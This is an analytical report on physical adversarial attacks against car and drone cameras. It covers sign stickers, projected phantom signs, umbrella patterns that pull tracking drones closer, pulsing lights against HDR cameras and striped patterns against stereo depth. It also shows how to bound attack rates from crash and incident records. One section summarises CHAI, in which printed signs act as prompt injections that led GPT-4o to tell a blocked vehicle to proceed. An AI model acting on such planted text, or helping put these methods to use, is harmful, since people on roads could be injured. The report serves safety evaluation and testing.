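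A detector can correctly identify a stop sign printed on a billboard or a shirt, and the car makes a mistake only if it obeys that sign. More training on what stop signs look like won't solve this. The software needs to use the sign's location, its size and whether it moves with a pedestrian. If someone wore the shirt at a junction to make cars stop, the camera would record the same image, so a fix for the accidental case would also work against this simplest version of the attack.

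Owners' videos show that cars make these errors, such as braking for the moon, but not how often, because people don't post videos of the many drives without an error.

Phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, is the more dangerous accidental error and the counterpart of an appearing attack. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into phantom braking in February 2022 after 354 complaints about Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y.

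Two later crashes show how hard it is to establish the cause. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes Teslas that stopped on freeways in Florida and Arizona in October 2025 before other vehicles hit them. The news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports Tesla filed under an NHTSA order covering crashes in which driver assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. The Florida report listed the system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as zero.

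Electrek suggested phantom braking as a possible factor. But TechRadar pointed out that the driver may have fallen asleep or become ill, and the car may then have stopped as designed. Tesla had blacked out the entries most likely to distinguish these explanations: the account of the crash, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. A deliberate attack that made the system detect a nonexistent object would also leave the system engaged and the car stopped.

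### NHTSA's inquiry into glare, fog and dust

The best-documented failures of vehicle cameras involve bad visibility rather than attacks. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is driver-assistance software that steers and brakes on ordinary streets while the driver supervises. It relies on cameras alone, because Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021. Tesla then added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

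NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. When it closed that stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the fatal crash killed a pedestrian.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

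People can also struggle to see through fog or into a low sun. The car's distinctive failure was to keep driving without detecting how poor its visibility was, or to warn too late for the driver to help. In most adversarial examples, by contrast, the image is clear and the model interprets it wrongly.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began to develop an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

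NHTSA then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. The number of vehicles covered rose from 2,410,002 to an estimated 3,203,754, and NHTSA added six more recent incidents that might be related. These figures don't give a failure rate, because the vehicle count includes cars that were never driven in fog with FSD on and the crash count is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that it couldn't uniformly identify crashes that happened with the software engaged because of limits in its data and labelling.

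NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for much of the data needed for a better estimate. Tesla must give its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would provide a denominator. It must also give the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training and test data, and how often the detection system produced true and false positives and negatives. NHTSA also requests everything related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document it considers relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of using cameras alone.

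In one request, NHTSA asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the system's ability to detect real problems. The two are hard to separate because a detection threshold that gives fewer false alarms usually also misses more real problems. Suppose that visibility is too poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and that the detector catches 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of clear ones. In 100,000 minutes, it would give 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so about nine in ten warnings would be false.

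A carmaker would want to raise the threshold or make the warning less intrusive, but either change could leave a driver unprepared in real fog. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made these changes and whether it tested how they affect drivers' ability to respond.

Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash in mid-October, still describes the inquiry as an engineering analysis and mentions no resulting recall.

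### Looking for a crash that someone caused on purpose

None of these sources reports a confirmed road crash caused by a deliberate visual attack. NHTSA describes glare and airborne obscurants in the nine crashes but doesn't mention an altered sign or object. None of the eight cases in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* involves a vehicle. The accounts of the two freeway crashes don't establish a cause, but they don't suggest that anyone tried to deceive the cars.

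This search is narrow because the crash records are American and mostly concern one manufacturer, and the survey dates from 2023. It could have missed cases that appear only in police files, insurance claims, court records, other carmakers' logs or records from other countries.

NHTSA's inquiry was also not designed to find attacks. In its letter, NHTSA made 24 numbered requests, but none was about whether someone had tampered with a sign, a road marking or another object. The letter's definition of reduced visibility includes light sources that stop the system from classifying objects properly. A lamp deliberately aimed at the car would meet that definition just as the sun does, so a crash it caused could end up in the same category as one caused by sun glare.

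Public records are of little help in the remaining cases. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), published in November 2026, also relied on redacted federal filings. It reported three further deaths in crashes where Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly engaged. An investigator who noticed stickers on a sign would probably have mentioned them in the account of the crash, but Tesla had blacked out that account in the two freeway cases.

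Basic facts can remain unconfirmed even when a crash is well documented. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The police had dashcam footage, and the driver reportedly told them that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. But according to Digital Trends, investigators had not independently confirmed that the software was active when the car crashed. They would need to establish that before investigating what the cameras had detected, let alone whether someone had interfered with the scene.

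To confirm a visual attack, an investigator would need the frames the car recorded and the exact software version it was running. The investigator could then replay the frames through that version, once with the suspicious object and once with an unaltered one in its place, to see whether the alteration changed the car's decision. This would distinguish a sign that caused a crash from a defaced sign that happened to be nearby, but it would not show who altered the sign or why.

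## Testing a vision system that is already on sale

Researchers can test a car's vision system by driving it past a road sign they have altered, then repeating the drive with an ordinary sign to see whether the alteration changed what the car did. A crash investigator would also have to find out whether a sign had been altered at all. These tests are slow and cover few products, but they give the most direct evidence on whether laboratory attacks work outside the laboratory.

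### Planning a test

A tester must first decide what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, he lacks the weights and usually uses a transfer attack, which he develops on a surrogate, a public model similar to the target. Outsiders can mostly run only black-box tests on a car. The manufacturer has the weights and could run both kinds. The white-box test is more cautious because a real attacker may obtain the weights. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study of camera drones, argues that an attacker could buy the same model of drone and reverse-engineer it.

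The tester should also decide what counts as a successful attack before the first run. For example, an attack meant to hide a stop sign might count as successful if the dashboard has not shown the sign by the time the car reaches it, regardless of the share of camera frames in which the detector missed it.

Each altered sign needs at least an unaltered sign in the same place and light as a control, because a car that misses ordinary signs would otherwise seem vulnerable to every attack. A stricter control is a sign with the same area covered by unoptimised stickers. Without it, a tester can't tell whether the optimisation had any effect beyond that of covering part of the sign.

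The tester then repeats every run, including the controls, and counts each full approach to the sign as one trial. The tester reports any fault to the manufacturer before publishing, so that the manufacturer has a chance to fix it.

### Four cars on a parking roof

Wang and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind on cars. They borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the makers, they name five models that include the four they tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car could read only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs, and one both, which gives five pairings of car and sign type.

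Wang and colleagues used three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector. The oldest comes from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), by the group behind the well-known stop-sign stickers. Zhao and colleagues published the second in 2019, and Jia and colleagues the third in 2022. None of the three groups had released its code, so the team rebuilt the attacks after consulting them and checked the results on research models. The rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. The team computed each attack on two surrogates, the public detectors YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Five pairings, three methods and two surrogates make 30 combinations.

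The team ran the tests on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The car started about 50 metres from the sign, too far away to detect it, and drove past at 5 mph, the speed limit there. The team tested each combination three times and judged the result by the dashboard display. A hiding attack on a stop sign succeeded if the sign did not appear before the car passed it. For speed limits, the team checked the display as the car passed the sign, because these cars show a new limit only then.

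| Car | Sign | Unaltered sign displayed | Attacks that worked in all three runs | Attacks that never worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | 3 of 3 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, a rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks that transferred to a model other than the one used to compute them. The ranking of the methods by reported rate didn't hold either. The 2018 method had the lowest reported transfer rate, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes. Jia and colleagues' method had the highest, 89.8%, and had reportedly also fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here.

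An attacker can try several patterns on his own car first and choose one that works, so the 6.67% is not the probability that a real attack would succeed. Two of the six patterns hid a stop sign from C2 every time, which is the important result for anyone who drives that car. The test found no working pattern for the other three cars, although someone with more patterns to try might find one.

The test included no signs with unoptimised stickers, so it can't fully separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the sign. But four other altered stop signs failed to fool C2, which suggests that covering alone was not enough, at least if the stickers were of similar size.

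Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five possible brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four. The team told all four manufacturers about the results and agreed not to reveal which car was which, so owners can't find out whether theirs is C2.

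### How much three runs can show

An attack that failed in all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, by the same 95% limit as for any clean record (1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63). For example, a sticker that hides the sign on six approaches out of ten would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. Any one of the 28 failed combinations could have a rate that high, but probably not many do, because some of their runs would then have succeeded. Similarly, the two combinations that succeeded in all three runs could have true rates as low as 37%.

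Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not have changed anything, because no combination gave mixed results and the car had several chances to detect the sign on each approach. They may be right about the roof on a sunny afternoon. But three identical results leave a wide range of possible rates, so they don't remove the need for a statistical test, although the paper suggests at one point that they do.

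Changing daylight limited how many times the team could test each sign. Three runs with each of 14 signs took more than two hours per car, because someone had to change the signs and drive back to the start each time. The team estimated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours. The light would change completely in that time, and it is one of the main factors in whether such attacks work. A manufacturer could spread the runs over many days at the same hour, or use several identical cars.

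### Signs that stay in memory

The team suspected that part of the gap came from software that runs after the detector. To check, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign in every run, even after a minute, while the fourth, C1, never kept it. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for at most about three seconds, so those three had evidently stored the sign along with its position.

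Suppose that a car with this memory has m separate opportunities to detect a sign and store it, and that an attack works with probability f at each one, independently of the others. Because hiding has to work every time and appearing only once:

hiding succeeds with probability fᵐ

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 50% and m = 5, hiding attacks succeed 3.1% of the time and appearing attacks succeed 96.9% of the time. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both.

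Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this formula to frame-by-frame results on research detectors whose weights the attacker knew. Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack worked in 87.1% of frames on average, but its calculated chance of hiding the sign from a system with memory was 45.1%. The corresponding figures were 56.8% and 6.6% for the 2018 attack, and 47.5% and 5.2% for Jia and colleagues' attack. The 2018 attack worked in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of those between 5 and 10 metres, so a car would usually have detected the sign shortly before reaching it.

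Appearing attacks benefited from the same change. Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack worked in about a third as many frames as their hiding attack, but its success rate under the formula is 87.6%. The team computed these figures for research models and did not try appearing attacks on the four cars.

The formula also shows that the roof test was probably easier for the cars than a normal road would be, because a slower car has more opportunities to store a sign. The number of opportunities is the distance over which the car can read the sign, divided by the distance it travels in the time it needs to store one. If the car can read a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to store it, it gets about 13 opportunities at 5 mph and only about two at 30 mph. With f still at 50%, a hiding attack would succeed about once in 11,000 approaches at 5 mph and about once in five at 30 mph. Attacks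 that failed on the roof might therefore work better in traffic, although higher speed can also blur the pattern.

Real opportunities are correlated, because the same sticker in the same light looks much the same from one second to the next. If the correlation were perfect, both attacks would succeed 50% of the time, however many opportunities there were. The actual correlation is somewhere between zero and perfect, and the cars' all-or-nothing results suggest that it is strong.

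A manufacturer could make false signs harder to plant by requiring several detections before the car stores a sign. The table shows the effect under the same assumptions, with five independent opportunities and an attack that has a 50% chance of working at each.

| Detections needed before the car stores a sign | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 18.8% | 81.3% |
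| 3 of 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 81.3% | 18.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 96.9% | 3.1% |

Changing the rule reduces one kind of failure but increases the other. To reduce both, the manufacturer has to make the detector harder to fool or check the sign against another source, such as a map.

It is less clear that memory explains why most attacks failed on the cars. Wang and colleagues call it a potential major factor. But C1, the only car without memory, resisted all six attacks, and the only car that missed a sign has memory. Something else must have protected C1, perhaps a detector very different from the surrogates.

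### The 2017 dispute about detectors

Researchers were already arguing in 2017 about whether laboratory attacks would work on real systems, though that dispute concerned detection, an earlier stage of the pipeline. The original stop-sign stickers fooled a classifier that received hand-cropped pictures of the sign. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two public detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the stop-sign team's own images and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published images, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates because they considered the effect too strong to need a significance test.

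They offered several explanations. Close cropping and resizing make the sign look nearly the same from every distance and angle, so a physical attack no longer has to work across most of that variation. A detector draws its own box around the sign and rarely places it exactly, so the pattern's position shifts slightly each time. The classifier also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, while each of YOLO's predictions drew on at least 64 by 64, so an attacker may need to change more pixels to outweigh the rest of the sign.

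These reasons are plausible, but the experiment couldn't test them. The stickers had been made for one classifier, and patterns often fail on models they were not made for, so the detectors may have resisted them for that reason alone. Shepherd also complains in *Three Paper Thursday* that the original researchers altered both of their training datasets without explaining the specific changes, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

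Lu and colleagues said that detectors might not be immune, but that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled one. Within months, in December 2017, three of the same researchers reported such objects in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. The stop-sign group conceded in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* that its earlier perturbations were not enough to fool detectors, and designed new ones that made detectors miss real stop signs or report ones that weren't there. *ShapeShifter* (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN with conspicuous patterns. A person would probably notice them but still recognize the sign.

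Lu and colleagues were right about those stickers, but their doubts about detectors in general did not last. The four-car test fits the same history, since attacks designed for detectors mostly failed against complete products. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a similar result for self-driving software, in which attacks that made the detector miss an object more than 70% of the time could still fail to change the car's behaviour after tracking, planning and control. If the 2017 dispute is a guide, attacks designed for these later stages may succeed more often.

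### Projected signs and false lanes

Most of the earlier successful attacks on cars and driver-assistance units made the system detect something that wasn't there. *MobilBye* (2019) used a portable projector, carried by a drone, to project traffic signs for a camera unit from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. The team studied how distance and ambient light affected the result. The attack didn't need an optimised pattern because the projector showed a picture of a sign.

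Later tests used much briefer images. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), which summarises an article in Wired, describes "phantom" images that lasted 0.42 seconds for a Tesla and 0.125 seconds for a Mobileye system. The effects included a wrong speed reading and a car stopping. At an assumed 30 frames per second, 0.125 seconds is about four frames. The success of such brief images agrees with the calculation for appearing attacks, although nobody has shown that these systems stored signs the way C2, C3 and C4 did.

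Security teams at Tencent and McAfee also tested Teslas. Tencent put stickers on the road surface, and McAfee put tape on a speed-limit sign. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes experiments in which markings on the road led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a fake lane into oncoming traffic. This failure is more serious than a missing symbol on a dashboard because the car steered the wrong way.

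These tests are consistent with the one on the parking roof, because the earlier teams looked for any method that worked on one or two products, while Wang and colleagues tried a fixed list of published methods on several. Teams that fail to fool a product are also less likely to publish, so the literature probably makes products look weaker than they are. Each result applies only to the software version tested, and manufacturers have updated their systems many times since.

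Unlike a sticker, a projected image disappears when the projector is switched off, so only the recorded frames could show that anyone had projected it.

### Drones that follow a person

The clearest recent successful attack on products is against drones. Many consumer drones can follow a person by keeping a box around them in the camera image. If the box shrinks, the software treats the person as moving away and flies the drone closer. Xie and colleagues printed patterns on umbrellas that made the tracker shrink its box to a small part of the umbrella, so the drone approached the person carrying it.

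Researchers attacked three drones on sale, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, in ten flights each, without access to the manufacturers' models. The Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. The attack brought it within 9 metres, close enough to catch it with a net gun, in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never made it crash. The two smaller drones normally follow at about 2 metres, and the attack made the Neo crash in six flights and the HoverAir in eight. With so few flights, the HoverAir's true crash rate could be between about 44% and 97%.

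Success here meant changing where the drone flew, which is about as close to system-level success as a test can get. The team also recorded the Mini 4 Pro's controller screen, which showed the tracking box shrinking before the drone descended, so the cause is fairly well established for that drone. Only one of the printed umbrella designs worked on the commercial drones, which is some evidence that the pattern mattered and not just the umbrella. It also means that an attacker without the vision model's weights had to try several designs.

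The attack brought a drone that the team built, running known tracking models, within 9 metres every time. For safety, an experimenter carried this drone forward by hand until the box returned to its original size, so the figure calls for some caution. The results on commercial drones were lower but came from real flights. Xie and colleagues reported the fault to both manufacturers before publication.

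Drones may be easier targets than sign readers because of feedback. When the drone moves closer, its camera sees the pattern in more detail, and a suitable pattern can then shrink the box further. Hiding a sign from a sign reader with memory is harder, because one good view of the sign is enough to defeat the attack.

*Banshee* (2026) also misled a drone's tracker, using sound to disturb the camera's stabilisation so that the tracker switched to the wrong target. The attack succeeded 60% of the time against the built-in tracking of a closed-source industrial drone in flight. Because it alters nothing in front of the camera, a manufacturer that tests only with altered objects would not find this weakness.

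### Attacks on exposure and depth

In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) studied high dynamic range (HDR) cameras, many of which take several exposures in quick succession and merge them. Merging works only if the light stays steady. The team aimed a pulsing light at the camera so that some exposures received much more light than others, and the merged picture often came out wrong.

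Most of the test devices were products, and the experiment on one of them, a Wyze security camera, was carefully controlled. The team compared the pulsing light with a steady light of equal measured brightness and with a light that flashed at random frequencies. The camera reacted as if the scene were too dark in all ten runs with the pulsing light and in none of the ten runs with each of the other lights, so brightness alone can't explain the effect. Results varied between devices, and some cameras produced brighter pictures instead of darker ones. A camera that wasn't using HDR also darkened in more than a quarter of frames, so strong light can disturb cameras without HDR too.

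The team also tested a comma 3X, a device that adds driver assistance to ordinary cars through software called OpenPilot. The screen normally showed a red blocked path when a traffic cone or another object was ahead, but it showed no path under the pulsing light. In the recorded video, the light severely darkened the area around the cone in 23% of frames, while a speed-limit sign became brighter.

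This last test is much weaker evidence of a danger on the road. The car was parked, the light was 3 metres in front of the camera, and the team did not observe what the detector or planning software did. They compared the result only with the light off, so ordinary glare might explain the missing path. In simulation, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres and almost disappeared in daylight.

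Stereo cameras have a different weakness. They find the same point in two images taken side by side and calculate its distance from how far it shifts between them:

distance = focal length × separation of the cameras ÷ shift

With two cameras 12 centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 20 metres ahead shifts by 6 pixels between the two images. If the back of the car has stripes that repeat every 6 pixels in the image, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour, measure a shift of 12 pixels and place the car 10 metres away.

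The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of this weakness on several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a test with a real vehicle at a closed site, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of it to be close enough to trigger braking. The university's account does not identify a commercial product or give success rates, so it shows a weakness in the method but not how often any car would fail. Fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker, which gives manufacturers another reason to fix it.

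A second camera doesn't necessarily protect against interference with the first. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested an Intel RealSense, a commercial stereo camera, with a scratched glass cover over one side. The estimated depth changed even though the other side was clean. The attacker has to reach the camera, which is easier on a parked car than on a drone in flight.

### Signs that give orders to a language model

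Some experimental robots and driving systems pass the camera image to a vision-language model, which describes the scene in text and chooses an action. Such a model can read a misleading sign correctly and still be deceived, because it may treat the words as an instruction. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) optimised the wording and appearance of signs to exploit this in *CHAI*. They needed only the model's answers, and tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL.

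In the physical test, another robot blocked a small robotic vehicle's path, so the correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly commanded the vehicle to proceed in 4.3% of cases. The rate rose to 87.8% with a printed sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with a sign beside it. InternVL's error rate rose from 17.4% without a sign to 54.3% with one on the obstacle and 42.1% with one beside it. One GPT-4o answer included the risk of a collision, followed by a statement that the sign suggested it was safe to move forward.

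In the control runs, the team removed the signs altogether instead of replacing them with harmless ones of the same size, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from the instruction. Other results in the study suggest that a sign's visual design matters. In a simulated drone-landing task, signs with well-chosen words but plain colours worked 25.5% of the time against GPT-4o, and optimising their appearance as well raised this to 72.8%.

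The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* brought the work wider attention, but its headline overstates the results. The driving results came from DriveLM, a research system, and the drone results came from simulation. None of the experiments used a road car or drone that is on sale. Someone testing a product built on such a model would also need to include legitimate instructions, such as a road worker's handwritten sign, because a car that ignored all unfamiliar text would pass the attack test but fail at roadworks.

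## Estimating how often a deployed system meets an attack

A carmaker deciding how much protection its stop-sign reader needs would want to know the exposure rate, which is the number of attacks a system meets per hour of operation, whether or not they succeed. An estimate takes three numbers:

exposure rate = attacks recognised ÷ (hours of operation × chance of recognising an attack)

The last number matters because many attacks may pass unnoticed. If engineers recognise one attack in ten, three recognised attacks suggest about thirty in total. Each available source lacks at least one of the three numbers.

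| Source | Count of attacks | Denominator | Chance of recognising one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Yes, mixed with research demonstrations | None | Unknown |
| Surveys of practitioners | Yes, from memory | People, not hours | Unknown |
| The phishing detector's logs | Candidates only | Pages in one queue | Unknown |
| A carmaker's driving logs | Only if someone looks | Hours driven | Measurable with staged attacks |
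| Road agencies' sign inspections | Defaced signs, not attacks | Signs inspected | Measurable with repeat inspections |

### Incident databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports on harm involving AI. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched it in August 2022, it held over 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion" returned 2 results and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6.

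A later search of the same database, described in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), gave a much higher number. A crawler using keywords and text similarity found 254 attacks from between 2018 and 2024. The database had grown, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. Even in March 2026 it held only 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Most of the gap must come from the search terms. A search for technical terms can miss news reports, since a journalist describing a car that misread a sign is unlikely to use the word "evasion". A search for attacks in general will also find many that don't involve cameras. Neither search counted attacks on vision systems separately.

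Some entries don't record an attack by a real adversary. *Incident 159* in the AI Incident Database is a security test, Tencent's research on Tesla's lane recognition, yet the entry lists Tesla as the alleged developer of a system "which harmed Tesla drivers". The editors have since downgraded it to an "issue", their term for a potential harm, because it doesn't meet their current criteria, but it keeps its incident number. An automatic classifier also put it under lack of capability or robustness, although the database has a separate category for security vulnerabilities and attacks. A search for the word "adversarial" would find the entry, but a search by the security category would miss it.

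The database also holds press articles about other demonstrations. IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) covers the well-known stop-sign stickers, and Hackread's *'Optical Adversarial Attack' uses low-cost projector to trick AI* (2021) covers a laboratory attack that projects computed patterns onto objects. The six hits from 2022 may well include research too, so we can't assume that all six were crimes.

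Trends in the database are also hard to interpret. According to the AI Incident Database's own history, its collectors at first left out results that were hypothetical, academic or harmless. *Defining an “AI Incident”* now describes "adaptive criteria" and a growing set of rules. Atherton (2026) reports that the editors added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, including some from older reporting and some for autonomous-vehicle incidents, and warns that the editors' way of working can produce pronounced clusters. In *Time*, Booth (2026) writes that incident reports rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but the number of AI products in use also rose, as presumably did the number of journalists writing about them.

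Other collections differ in size by more than a factor of ten. The AIAAIC Repository, which also covers controversies over algorithms and automation, held 1,009 incidents in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). The OECD's largely automatic monitor of news stories lists about 18,000 incidents and hazards. It gives incidents as a share of all AI events in the news, which is the wrong denominator for estimating how often deployed systems are attacked. That share would fall if newspapers covered more product launches, even if the number of attacks stayed the same. The monitor also includes demonstrations. For example, the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) describes a content creator who wore the shirt to show that the cars would stop for it.

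People disagree about what counts as an attack. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) describes how McAfee's researchers put a small sticker on a speed-limit sign, which made a Mobileye camera read 35 as 85. Mobileye replied that the altered sign might fool a person too, and that it does not consider tricking the camera to be an attack. A manufacturer that uses this definition could honestly report no attacks on its cameras, even if people had tricked them in this way.

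### What practitioners have noticed

Surveys can uncover incidents that never made the news. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 people who work with AI whether their AI systems had been circumvented, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. The researchers then asked for short descriptions and classed only five of the 24 cases as attacks on a model.

| What the respondents described | People |
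|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoned training data | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other attacks not specific to machine learning | 4 |
| Too little to classify | 9 |

In one of the three evasion cases, job applicants spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two were image-recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths. Those respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose, so the survey contains no confirmed attack on a camera.

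If the 139 respondents were a random sample, that result would put an upper limit of about 2% on the share of practitioners who had recognised such an attack and described it clearly. But Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and 56 respondents worked for organisations that were still developing or deploying models. Only about eight said their organisation worked in computer vision. Even if none of those eight had seen an attack, that would be consistent with 31% of such people having seen one. A perfect sample would still give only a share of people, which can't be converted into attacks per hour because one engineer may be responsible for a prototype and another for a million cars.

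One respondent described users testing different comments to learn what would trigger a spam filter, then sharing what they learned. This is a manual version of the query-based probing in the research literature.

Later collections do not fill the gap. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with newly collected ones to compile 32 AI security incidents. They trace many of these to neglect of ordinary security and privacy practices. *Position* (2024), which proposes a standard way to describe AI security incidents, says such incidents do not seem to occur widely, but it cites Grosse's group for this, so the two are not independent evidence.

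### Few attacks or few reports

The thin record may mean that attacks are rare or that people rarely report them, and there is good reason to expect some under-reporting. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a security flaw. Only four policies explicitly invited reports of adversarial examples, and one excluded them. Most of these vendors sell software, so carmakers may be better or worse. Companies may also report attacks privately. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes a MITRE site that accepts confidential reports from them. If the site works well, some of the best-documented attacks will be missing from public counts.

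Crash forms don't help much either. The Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria, a voluntary US guideline for police crash reports, has an entry for a traffic-control device that was inoperative, missing or obscured. An officer could use it for a stop sign covered in stickers, but also for one hidden by an overgrown hedge. To record an attack on a camera, the officer would have to notice the alteration, suspect that it affected the software and write this in the free-text account. Tesla has blacked out the equivalent account in its federal reports.

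The absence of public reports is stronger evidence that attacks are rare if each attack is likely to become public. Suppose that attackers had fooled cars' vision systems 100 times. If each attack had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 3 in 100,000, so the absence of reports would be strong evidence that fewer attacks had occurred. If the chance were 1%, we would hear about none of them 37% of the time. Nobody has measured this chance. It is surely higher for an attack that injures someone than for one that only stops a symbol from appearing on the dashboard, so the absence of reports is better evidence against attacks that cause injuries.

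### Ten million hours without a recognised attack

A carmaker could do better than the public record, because it knows how far its cars have driven. Suppose that a fleet drives T hours, that attacks arrive independently at a rate λ per hour, and that engineers recognise a share q of them. The chance of recognising none is e^(−λqT). Setting it to 5%, as for any clean record, gives the upper limit:

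λ = 2.996 ÷ (qT), or about 3 ÷ (qT)

Assuming ten million hours and q = 10%, the limit is 3 attacks per million hours. Ignoring q would give 0.3. At q = 1% the limit rises to 30, and without evidence that q is above zero, there is no limit.

Enough driving hours are easy to accumulate, since at an assumed 300 hours per car per year, 33,000 cars would complete ten million hours in a year. Measuring q is harder, and the best way to do it is to stage attacks. The carmaker could put altered signs on a test route, send ordinary cars past them, and count how many the log reviewers find without being warned. If they found 3 out of 30, the estimate of q would be 10%, but its 95% lower limit would be only 2.8%. Using that lower limit would raise the upper limit on the exposure rate to about 11 per million hours. This combined limit has a guaranteed confidence of only 90%, because each part can be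 wrong 5% of the time. It also applies only to the kinds of attack the carmaker staged.

A worse problem is that attacks don't arrive independently. When someone puts a sticker on a sign at a busy junction, every passing car encounters it until somebody removes the sticker. If 500 cars from the fleet pass each altered sign, those 500 encounters count as one independent event.

If reviewers are certain to recognise an altered sign by its 500th encounter, the clean record limits the number of such signs to 3. That allows 1,500 encounters in total, or 150 per million hours. If reviewers' failures are shared, so that they have only one 10% chance of recognising each sign however many cars pass it, the limit rises to 30 signs, or 1,500 encounters per million hours. The same driving record therefore allows a rate 50 to 500 times higher than the earlier figure of 3 per million, which was too optimistic.

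### Why nearly all alarms would be false

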